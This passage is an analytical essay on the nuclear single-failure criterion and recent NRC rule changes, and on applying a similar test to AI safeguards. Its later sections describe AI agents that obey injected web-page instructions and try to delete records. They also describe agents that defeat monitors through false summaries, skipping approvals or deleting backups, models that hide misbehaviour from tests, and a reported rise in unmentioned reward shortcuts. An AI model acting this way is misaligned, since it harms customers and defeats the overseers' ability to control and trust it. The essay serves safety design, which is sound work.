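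| Set reliability targets | Each safety function would have to meet a target, using diversity as well as redundancy | Regulators would need a way to decide when a plant had missed its target |

The difficulty with choosing failures by frequency is that the frequencies of the dropped sequences add up. If an analyst drops 1,000 sequences and each would happen once in 100 million years, at least one of them will happen about once in 100,000 years. The staff therefore wanted owners to show that the combined frequency of everything they left out was small.

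Reliability targets would be the most logical replacement. Suppose regulators allow each type of event to cause core damage at most once in a million years. If the event happens once every ten years, the safety function may fail only once in 100,000 demands. Two identical trains would probably not be enough, because shared failures alone could exceed that rate. If the event happens once in 10,000 years, the function may fail once in 100 demands, and one good train might be enough. The single-failure criterion requires a spare train and nothing more in both cases. But reliability targets would also be the hardest replacement to enforce, for the reason the pump example shows.

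The advisory committee had reviewed a draft in June 2005 and agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose an alternative. It wanted the staff to ask industry and the public whether the benefits would justify the work. The commissioners approved publishing the technical report for comment. In May 2006, NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006) asked the public which option to choose and whether to pursue it as part of a new set of rules called Part 53.

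According to *Application of the Single Failure Criterion* (2019), Doane's NRC paper on the NuScale valve, the NRC folded the question into a wider plan to base its reactor rules on risk. In 2007 the staff advised against starting new rules of that kind until someone identified a specific need, and the commissioners agreed.

### The largest pipe break

In November 2005 the NRC also proposed a narrower change, a voluntary rule that would have divided coolant pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Owners would have analyzed smaller breaks as before. For larger ones they would still have had to show that the core stayed cool, but they could have used realistic methods without assuming a single failure or the loss of grid power.

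In *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), the NRC reasoned that large pipe breaks are very rare and that concentrating on them could make plants worse at handling more likely accidents. It drew on experts' estimates of how often pipes of each size would break to set the dividing line between large and smaller breaks. It then considered causes the experts had left out, such as earthquakes and heavy loads dropped on pipes.

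The history of the requirement to cope with the largest pipe break favors caution about relaxing it. Before 1966, US reactors didn't need high-capacity emergency cooling, because designers relied on the containment to hold whatever a melted core released. Reviews of larger reactors that year suggested that a melting core might break through the containment, and a task force concluded in 1967 that such plants needed stronger emergency cooling. The largest pipe break became the standard for sizing it. Pumps of that size may also help in accidents that nobody specified, and the estimated frequency of large breaks doesn't account for this benefit.

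The proposal never took effect. Staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in December 2010 (NRC, 2016) and asked to withdraw it in April 2012 (NRC, 2020). In January 2016 they put it on a list of work to drop, and the NRC (2016) announced the end of the project that October. A related effort, to stop assuming that the grid fails when a pipe breaks, had already stalled. Staff had recommended abandoning it because they didn't expect it to produce a measurable gain in safety.

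The idea has since returned in the NRC's draft rule for more highly enriched fuel. According to an NRC account of the advisory committee's February 2025 letter, the draft rule used a transition break size, which the committee called a major change from precedent. NRC staff have also drafted guidance that would let owners use exemptions to treat some break locations as beyond the design basis. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) proposes that the NRC go further and remove the complete break of a main coolant pipe from the design basis by a formal rule. It argues that inspections, and the tendency of such pipes to leak before they break, make a sudden rupture extremely unlikely even in an earthquake.

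### Analyzing sequences of failures

Developers of reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant found another way to avoid the criterion. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry-led effort, wrote a method for choosing and analyzing accidents by risk, which the NRC endorsed in 2020. An analyst lists possible sequences, each consisting of an initiating event and the equipment that works or fails afterwards, then estimates how often each sequence would happen and what radiation dose it would cause. The dose limit is lower for more frequent sequences. Doane's paper concluded that the method removes the need for the single-failure criterion when analyzing design-basis accidents, because the sequences already include combinations of failures.

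Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 years, and the plant has two trains that each fail once in 100 demands, with 5% of failures shared:

| Sequence | Happens about once in | Single-failure analysis | Project's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, with both trains working | 1,000 years | Covers it | Covers it |
| Event, with one train failed | 50,000 years | Covers it | Covers it |
| Event, with both trains failed | 1.7 million years | Leaves it out | Covers it |

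The project's method generally covers sequences expected at least once in two million years, which just includes the loss of both trains. But if only 3% of failures were shared, that sequence would happen about once in 2.5 million years, too rarely to be included. The share is hard to estimate, especially for a new design. Analysts can allow for this by using the upper end of the estimate, and the method also includes a separate assessment of defense in depth.

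Part 53, the new optional licensing route, takes a similar approach. Applicants must evaluate the risk from sequences of failures, but they need not assume one failure in every safety system. They may not rely exclusively on a single design feature, human action or program to meet the safety criteria, however robust it is.

This ban is broader than the single-failure criterion because it applies to whole layers of protection. A plant with one cooling train and a completely different backup method of removing heat might satisfy Part 53, although the train alone would fail the criterion. Two identical trains with no other backup would pass the criterion but might not satisfy Part 53 if reviewers counted them as one feature. The ban is also vaguer, because reviewers must judge how much a second layer has to contribute before the plant no longer relies exclusively on the first.

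### The July 2026 proposal

Most US plants operate under the older rules in Part 50, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now wants to revise. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency, through Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The resulting package came out on July 1, 2026, and contains 17 sets of changes by Power Magazine's count. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

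The package would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria, including the seven that mention a single failure, without requesting an exemption. Applicants would instead justify an alternative in the application and show that the design keeps adequate defense in depth and safety margins. Mike Franovich, an NRC executive, told the advisory committee in NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026) that staff and applicants often waste time debating whether a design needs an exemption. The package would also remove a specific requirement to analyze what happens when a control rod is ejected or dropped, and let applicants propose a different accident for testing reactivity control.

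DG-1454, draft guidance issued with the package, would sort events by how often they are likely to start. The table is based on the description in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

| Frequency per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more (at least once in 10,000 years) | Design-basis event | Traditional pessimistic methods, to show that safety-related equipment is sufficient |
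| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, with credit for ordinary equipment that the event doesn't affect |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (less than once in a million years) | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the middle category, applicants would also have to show adequate defense in depth and check for "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions would make the outcome much worse. The frequencies are upper estimates, at 95% confidence. An event expected once in 30,000 years would still be a design-basis event if it could plausibly happen once in 5,000. This is sensible because applicants benefit less from poor data.

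The guidance sorts initiating events, whereas the Licensing Modernization Project sorts whole sequences of events. The committee warned that this difference could cause confusion. Because of it, the guidance may also address only half of the critics' case. Applicants could drop pessimistic assumptions for rare events, but a common event followed by the loss of both trains would still get little attention unless a separate rule, such as the blackout rule, covered it.

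### Too strict or too loose?

The advisory committee supported the package overall but objected to a statement in DG-1454 that compliance with Part 50 inherently provides adequate defense in depth. It agreed that this holds for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote Part 50. It found the claim "not evident" for new designs, because the rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns came from experience with water-cooled plants. New reactors may use unfamiliar coolants and passive systems, and they have little operating history. The committee suggested that applicants with new designs would need a separate assessment of defense in depth, and asked the staff to explain when compliance alone is enough.

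This objection seems right. A reactor cooled by molten salt might easily survive a long blackout but still be vulnerable to salt freezing in a pipe, and no rule written for water-cooled plants would lead anyone to check for that.

Part 53 keeps design-basis accidents, a safety-related class of equipment and a fixed dose limit, so an applicant with a thorough risk assessment still has to do a second kind of analysis. Some supporters of new reactors complain that this makes even Part 53 too deterministic. The extra work is a real burden, particularly for a small reactor that contains little radioactive material. But the second analysis relies less on failure rates, and new designs have few records from which to estimate those rates. On that ground, fixed assumptions are most useful for new designs, but the NRC has gone furthest in giving them up for those designs.

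Others fear that the changes will weaken safety. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that it would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. The advisory committee cautioned more mildly that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that rules written so broadly and quickly might contradict each other.

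Under the proposal, the owner of an existing plant could use risk estimates to justify a change without prior NRC review if it raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in two million and the plant's total stayed below one in 10,000. A plant that starts at one in 50,000 could make about 160 such changes before reaching the ceiling. The owner would also have to show that the plant kept adequate defense in depth, but the committee also found little guidance on how to judge this. It recommended that NRC staff concentrate on these judgments when they first audit such changes.

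### Where the proposal stands

The staff told the committee in July that they aimed to finish the rule in 2026. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade group, referred to a November completion date in comments that the NRC published, and urged the agency to grant exemptions in the meantime. The package was not final on October 22, when the NRC announced a different rule that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. The NRC chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version of the package around the turn of the year. Until they adopt one, an applicant under Part 50 needs an exemption to depart from the General Design Criteria.

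A second package followed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the package covers earthquake design, control-room staffing and the reporting of defects, among other subjects.

The advisory committee's role is also changing. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The committee should still be able to examine defense in depth in a first-of-a-kind reactor, but it may see less of the routine work in which small exceptions accumulate.

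## What would a single-failure rule require of an AI deployment?

AI companies also rely on layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers, check who is using the service, and review conversations afterward. Under a single-failure rule, a company would have to show that its system stays within a set limit on harm when any one safeguard fails. This would be hard to show because safeguards that look separate may depend on one another, and some act only after the harm has begun.

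### Proposals to borrow from nuclear safety

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear regulators check every part of a plant individually, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. She argued that AI companies could adopt these methods immediately for high-risk uses. But she opposed a general licensing scheme for AI and thought that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms.

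Other papers borrow particular tools from nuclear safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes defense in depth from reactor safety and cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety that some nuclear regulators require. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them into four groups. One group concerns domestic safety regulation and includes Wasil's proposal that developers of high-risk AI be required to show that they keep risk below set limits.

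*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) comes closest to a single-failure rule. It cites the civil aviation requirement that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and discusses how AI developers might define design-basis events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, and argues that AI risk management should too.

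Layers are often recommended, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "nobody says what a layer is worth". A single-failure test would partly answer this by removing each layer in turn. The version below is extrapolated from the reactor rules, not taken from any regulator or standard, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### The rule, step by step

| Step | Reactor | AI deployment |
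|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and set a limit | Fuel cladding must stay below 2,200°F | An attacker must have less than a 1% chance of getting a usable answer |
| 2. List the events | A coolant pipe breaks | A user seeks help with a weapon, a model acts against its instructions, or a thief copies the model |
| 3. List the safeguards and what they depend on | Pumps, with their power and cooling | Filters, with the models, servers and staff behind them |
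| 4. Decide which earn credit | Safety-related equipment | Safeguards that act in time and have passed tests for that event |
| 5. Assume each one fails, along with everything that fails as a result | A generator doesn't start, so its pumps stay idle | A filter stops working, so reviewers get no alerts |
| 6. Compare the worst result with the limit | Is the cladding still cool enough? | Is the attacker's chance still below 1%? |

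The main difference is that people often try to defeat AI safeguards, while reactor safety analysis deals mostly with accidents. US reactor security rules, however, cover deliberate attacks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a plant must withstand a "design basis threat", an assumed attacker with specified abilities. It must also have two alarm stations, arranged so that a "single act" by that attacker cannot disable both.

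An AI rule could use similar wording. If one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) defeated both the model's training and the filter, the analyst would count that as one failure.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is harder to handle because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or account checks. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control system for generative AI, leaves stolen weights out of scope. Reactor regulators similarly exclude a rupture of the reactor vessel, but only because owners must go to great lengths to prevent one. An AI company that wanted the same exclusion should have to show that its security is very strong. The reactor security rule generally requires at least two physical barriers in front of vital equipment, which would be a reasonable starting point for weights.

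### Which safeguards would earn credit?

A credited safeguard would have to act before the harm occurs. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) describes five places to put safeguards, from before a user submits a request to after the answer arrives. Safeguards in the last place can only limit the use of harmful material that someone already has.

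The company would also need evidence that the safeguard works in the event under analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, give very low confidence in components built by machine learning. They suggest surrounding such components with "guards", simpler programs that check a few things and are easier to verify. Under a strict reading, refusal training might get no credit. A more workable rule would base its credit only on its miss rate against testers at least as capable as the assumed attacker.

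Finally, the company must be able to tell when a safeguard has stopped working. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tire, but may not discover a flat spare until it's needed. Similarly, a broken filter that approves everything can look like a working filter when there is nothing to block. Reactor analysts must assume that any failure their tests cannot reveal has already happened. Under a similar rule, an AI company would need tests that reveal hidden failures. It could regularly send the filter answers that it ought to block. Nuclear plants test their intrusion alarms at least every seven days, and an AI company could easily test a filter every few minutes.

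### A chatbot that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company serves a language model online, and the model knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The company has four safeguards:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- An output filter reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones before the user sees them.
- Account checks hold each person to one account and 1,000 requests on sensitive topics.
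- Human reviewers read the conversations that the filter flags, usually the next day.

The postulated event is a patient attacker who uses all 1,000 requests. The limit is a 1% chance that any of them produces a usable answer, so the safeguards may let through only about one request in 100,000. Refusal training and the filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. For now, the analyst assumes their misses are independent.

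| Assumed failure | Also lost | What remains before the answer is sent | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Refusal training, filter and account checks | 0.1% |
| Refusal training | Nothing, if the filter is independent | Filter and account checks | 63% |
| Output filter | Human review, which depends on the filter's flags | Refusal training and account checks | 63% |
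| Account checks, so the attacker opens 100 accounts | Nothing | Refusal training and filter, against 100,000 requests | 10% |
| Human review | Nothing | Refusal training, filter and account checks | 0.1% |

When all the safeguards work, the attacker's chance of success is a tenth of the limit. But the deployment fails the test, because losing any one of the first three safeguards raises that chance well above the limit. Real attackers may succeed more often than the table suggests, since they learn from failed attempts and share what works.

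Refusal training and the filter are like two pumps that can each supply only part of the water the core needs. One solution is to add a third safeguard, such as a second filter that also misses one request in 1,000. If all three miss independently, any two would let through one request in a million. The attacker with 100 accounts would have a 0.01% chance of getting past all three, and the deployment would pass.

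The company could instead make refusal training and the filter each good enough to meet the limit alone, missing no more than one request in 100,000. To show this for one safeguard with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 realistic attempts without a miss.

Some failures have a simpler remedy. If the filter crashes, the company can withhold answers until the filter is running again. The company still needs the regular tests to catch a filter that keeps running but approves everything.

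### When the filter shares the model's flaws

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a filter as separate from the model that writes the answers, which lets researchers measure the filter's effect separately. But a separate filter can still share the model's weaknesses. A company might build its filter from the same base model as the chatbot, meaning the network after general training but before specialized training. If that base model doesn't connect a particular laboratory technique with weapons, the chatbot may explain the technique and the filter may approve the explanation. The filter in the second row of the table would then fail along with the chatbot, and nothing would stop the answer.

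US reactor rules are fairly lenient about defects shared across digital equipment. According to NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary*, a shared defect gets a separate and easier analysis than a single malfunction does. An AI company that copied the rules faithfully could therefore pass the single-failure test with a filter that shares the chatbot's flaws, provided it dealt with those flaws in the separate analysis.

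A single-failure rule for AI should include shared flaws in its main test. A reactor accident would expose a software defect only by chance, but attackers search for defects and can exploit the same one repeatedly once they find it.

Eslamimehr gives a formula that shows how much they matter. Let γ (gamma) be the probability of a shared failure, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the miss rates of the individual layers when no shared failure occurs. If the layers are otherwise independent, then:

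probability that all layers miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

Adding layers leaves γ unchanged, as with shared failures in pumps. If one request in 10,000 exploits a flaw common to every safeguard, the company can't guarantee a miss rate below one in 10,000, however many layers it adds. That rate is ten times the limit in the example. If the company knows nothing about how its layers' failures are related, it can claim only that the layers together miss no more often than the best one alone.

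Building the filter from another company's base model should reduce γ, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that even programs written by different AI models fail on the same tests more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Review after the answer is sent

In the example, losing human review does not change the attacker's chance of success, because the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer reads it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) makes the related point that, in safety engineering generally, it is better to detect a hazard early and stop it in real time when responding afterward would be too slow or dangerous.

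Reviewers can still close the account, warn the authorities, and find weaknesses for the company to fix. If the company defined the harm as a finished weapon instead of a dangerous answer, reviewers might have months to act. But they would depend on the police finding the attacker, and the company couldn't take the information back. For a company's own safeguards, it seems better to define the harm as the dangerous answer and count review as a later level of defense.

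A company could earn credit for human review by holding flagged answers until someone approved them. Users with legitimate questions would have to wait, so this would probably be practical only for a small range of topics.

### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In the chatbot example, that would remove the output filter, the account checks and the human review at once, because users could run the model on their own computers. Only safeguards inside the weights, such as refusal training, would remain, and a user can often undo refusal training with a little further training. The deployment would then have one safeguard left to test, and would exceed the limit when it failed.

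*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests a stronger approach, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The paper also combines this with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The combination was better than data filtering alone at resisting attackers who put examples of harmful answers in the prompt or manipulated the model's internal signals. But circuit-breaking improved resistance to tampering, such as further training, only slightly, if at all.

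Such a model has two safeguards, so a single-failure analysis is possible. The analyst would first assume that a user has trained away the circuit-breaking, then check whether the missing knowledge alone would keep the model within the limit. Next, the analyst would assume the data filter had missed some important documents and check whether circuit-breaking alone would keep the model within the limit. The second check looks hard to pass when users can tamper with the model. A user might also defeat both safeguards in one act by training the model on biology papers.

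Part 53, the new US reactor licensing route, defines defense in depth as at least two independent and redundant layers, in the text that Lexaris reproduces. That definition weighs against an exception for a developer who argues that missing knowledge is as dependable as a thick steel vessel. The developer would have a clearer case if it showed that the model would stay within the limit with every safeguard removed, and so needs no safeguards against this harm. It would have to be confident in that result, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

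### An autonomous agent

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a failure at one stage of an agent's work can spread through the rest. If an attacker corrupts what the agent reads, checks on its actions may not fully undo the damage.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers and can delete customer records. The company has trained the agent to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, but it reads a page containing such instructions, follows them, and tries to delete all the records. A second model monitors the agent, the server requires an engineer's approval for large deletions, and the company keeps backups.

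The analyst assumes that the agent's training fails, then looks for everything that depends on the agent behaving well:

- If the monitor reads only the agent's own summary of its actions, a false summary defeats the monitor too.
- If the agent is responsible for asking the engineer, it can simply not ask.
- If the agent can change its own permissions or delete the backups, those safeguards are lost as well.

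A company could list four safeguards and lose them all when the agent misbehaves. The solution is to separate the safeguards from the agent, much as a reactor's protection system is separated from its ordinary controls. The monitor should get its information directly from the servers, and the approval rule should run on a system the agent can't change. Similarly, under the reactor security rule, an operator in one alarm station cannot change the status of a detection point without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other.

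A late safeguard, such as a backup, can sometimes receive credit. If the limit is one hour without customer records and staff can restore them from a backup in 30 minutes, the system stays within the limit. A backup would not help if the agent published the records, since people could keep copies.

A model that deliberately works against its instructions is a harder case. Developers run tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and might then train it to pass those tests. The former ExxonMobil engineer warns that this training can also teach the model to hide bad behavior, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. In that case, the analysis should give less credit for good results on those tests and rely more on safeguards outside the model.

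### Safeguards that are down for updates

Companies update their models and filters often, and a filter may be unavailable or poorly matched to a new model during an update. Regulators let a reactor run for a limited time with one cooling train under repair, partly because the fuel would still need cooling after a shutdown.

An online chatbot has no equivalent of decay heat, because it stops producing answers when the company stops the service. The case for running it with a safeguard missing is therefore much weaker than for a reactor, at least where customers don't urgently need the service. Stopping an agent halfway through a task, however, might leave a hospital's records or a payment system in a bad state.

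Attackers can also choose when to act, so averaging the risk over time can understate it. A filter that is down for one hour a week is unavailable only 0.6% of the time, but an attacker who notices the outage can send every request during that hour.

The IAEA guidance that Basic and Vrbanic summarize calls for operating limits that specify how to move a plant to a safer state when required equipment is missing, and how quickly. For a chatbot, the safer state could be a version that doesn't answer questions on dangerous topics. The reactor security rule also requires owners to compensate for failed equipment. When a machine that searches people entering the plant is out of service, guards must search them by hand. Similarly, an AI company could keep an old filter running until its replacement has passed its tests.

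Updates can cause failures too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world. A company that updates its model and filter on the same day, using the same new training data, risks introducing one flaw into both. It could stagger the updates, as nuclear plants can with maintenance on redundant pumps. Eslamimehr proposes a signed record for each release, listing its tests, thresholds, approvals and expiry date, along with a way to return to an earlier approved version.

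### What would it cost?

Each additional filter uses computing power, slows down answers, and can block harmless ones. Suppose a service generates ten million harmless answers a day, and each of three filters wrongly blocks one in 1,000. If any filter can block an answer, users lose about 30,000 harmless answers a day.

Reactors reduce false alarms by requiring two sensor channels to agree. If the company required two of its three filters to agree before blocking an answer, wrongful blocks would fall to about 30 a day, assuming the filters make mistakes independently. But if one filter then failed silently, a dangerous answer would get through whenever either of the others missed it. This would happen about once in 500 attempts, while the limit in the chatbot example is one in 100,000. For the most severe harms, the company would probably have to let any single filter block an answer and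 accept more wrongful blocks.

Eslamimehr's proposal also treats wrongful refusals, loss of privacy, delay and the burden of review as real drawbacks, but doesn't let them override the ceiling on catastrophic risk. Eslamimehr tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 84 cases each. The models rarely complied with harmful requests, and differed mainly in how well they helped with harmless requests and redirected unsafe ones. Such a small test can't establish a miss rate near one in 100,000, but it suggests that companies should measure lost usefulness along with safety.

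The cost of a single-failure rule would be easier to justify if the rule covered only severe harms. A company could apply the full test to requests about weapons-related biology and exempt requests for recipes and homework help, much as nuclear plants apply the strictest requirements only to safety-related equipment.

### Can the rule work without an agreed list of events?

Reactor analysts start from a list of design-basis events, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Touzet and colleagues call a finite list "unworkable" for advanced AI, for three reasons. General-purpose models can behave in too many ways, and new abilities may emerge. These models can also find ways around safety rules. Finally, nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of an AI system. Gutfraind and Bier likewise doubt that analysts can list every event when attackers adapt.

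Nuclear regulation didn't begin with a finished list either. In CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the US rules, a footnote to the definition of loss-of-coolant accidents still describes details of the type, size and orientation of pipe breaks as "under development". Regulators worked around this by requiring plants to survive a severe case, the complete break of the largest coolant pipe, as well as smaller breaks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* also allows the values that bound a design to come from generally accepted practice or from analysis of a postulated accident.

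AI regulators could likewise start with a few severe cases. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using worst-case events that bound many others, although they admit that adequate coverage may be difficult for AI. For misuse, regulators could describe the attacker instead of listing attacks, as reactor security rules do. The attacker might be, for example, a trained biologist with a valid account, 1,000 requests and a month to work. Testers could then try methods that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

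The objection remains strong for a model that acts against its instructions, because analysts can't easily describe a future model's abilities, and the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove, and don't conclude that AI should give up deterministic methods. Until that research succeeds, analysts can still assume that the model has failed and check what the outside safeguards would do, as in the server example.

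An incomplete list also weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. A company that passes has shown only that its system can withstand the listed events. But if one jailbreak defeats both the model and its filter, the company has found a real weakness, whatever else the list omits.

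## Do AI safeguards fail independently?

Suppose a company runs every AI answer past two filters, and each filter misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the filters fail independently, 0.25% of dangerous answers get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If half of the dangerous answers that one filter misses also get past the other, the figure is 2.5%, which is ten times as high, and adding the second filter only halves the number of dangerous answers that reach users. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI models and safeguards often share weaknesses, although much of it tested models on exam questions rather than safety work.

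A company can detect overlap this large with a fairly small test. In a test with 1,000 dangerous answers, each filter would miss about 50. If the filters shared half their misses, about 25 answers would get past both, compared with two or three if they failed independently. Small overlaps are much harder to rule out, because joint failures are too rare to show up in a test of that size.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

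Many filters and monitors are themselves language models, so they may share blind spots with the models they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested for shared errors using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One was from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (349 models, 12,032 questions), and the other from Helm, a Stanford project (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. For Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

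Buying the filter from a different developer may reduce shared errors less than expected. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

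Kim and colleagues measured how often two failing models choose the same wrong answer, which is not quite what a filter's owner needs to know. A filter only allows or blocks, so the owner needs to know how often both filters fail on the same item. A measure called error consistency comes closer:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is that share for two independent models of the same accuracy. Error consistency is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. In the opening example, independent filters would agree on 90.5% of dangerous answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Filters that share half their misses agree on 95%, so their error consistency is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

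In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favored and how strongly. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the adjustment for accuracy. Difficult questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the type most people use.

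The same researchers had nine models grade answers from 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. But the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% against 51%. A monitor that reviews the work of a similar model may be too lenient in the same way.

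It isn't clear how far these results apply to safeguards. Goel and colleagues note that they found correlations, not causes, and could test only multiple-choice questions. A developer also trains a filter specifically to recognize danger, which could make its mistakes either more or less like the chatbot's. Goel and colleagues also cite a finding more directly relevant to safeguards. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two function similarly.

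*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports correlated errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A vote is a poor comparison for safety filters, though, because companies can let any one filter block an answer. A better measure is how often at least one model was right, which was on 98.4% of the questions. All the models failed on only 1.6%, against 9.5% for the best model alone, so the others caught some of its errors. But two independent models as good as the best one would both fail on just 0.9% of questions, so the 15 real models together did worse than two independent ones would have. Some of the real models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses, too.

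Older models also share failures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested failed on the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Some of those questions may have had a wrong answer key, which would make every model look mistaken.

### Weaknesses shared by training methods

Before a company adds any filter, it trains the model to behave well, often by several methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. If so, using several adds little protection over using one.

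Dung and Mai judged seven methods against seven conditions. The table covers four of the methods:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly.
- In AI feedback, another model does the rating, following written principles.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

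| Could this make the method fail? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
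| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human and AI feedback share five of these weaknesses, so using both gives less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only the last one, and Dung and Mai suggest trying to combine them. But they knew of no leading model trained by debate, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, is the only one of the seven methods that avoids the weakness in the last row. Its drawback is the seventh condition, which the table leaves out. Developers may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, and Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its rivals for some time.

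The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. If two methods have a "yes" in the same row, that condition could undermine both, but the table doesn't show how likely the condition is or whether both methods would fail on the same occasion. Their summary table also conflicts with their text on one method not shown here. They deliberately left out monitoring and other safeguards that work even when training has failed. The analysis is useful mainly as a checklist of dependencies to investigate.

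### How a training error can blind a monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a safeguard in which an automated monitor reads this reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent. The monitor can work because developers usually grade only the final answer, so the reasoning may reveal plans that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. If developers also grade the reasoning, training can make the monitor less effective.

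Google found a case of this in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut is a way to score well without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

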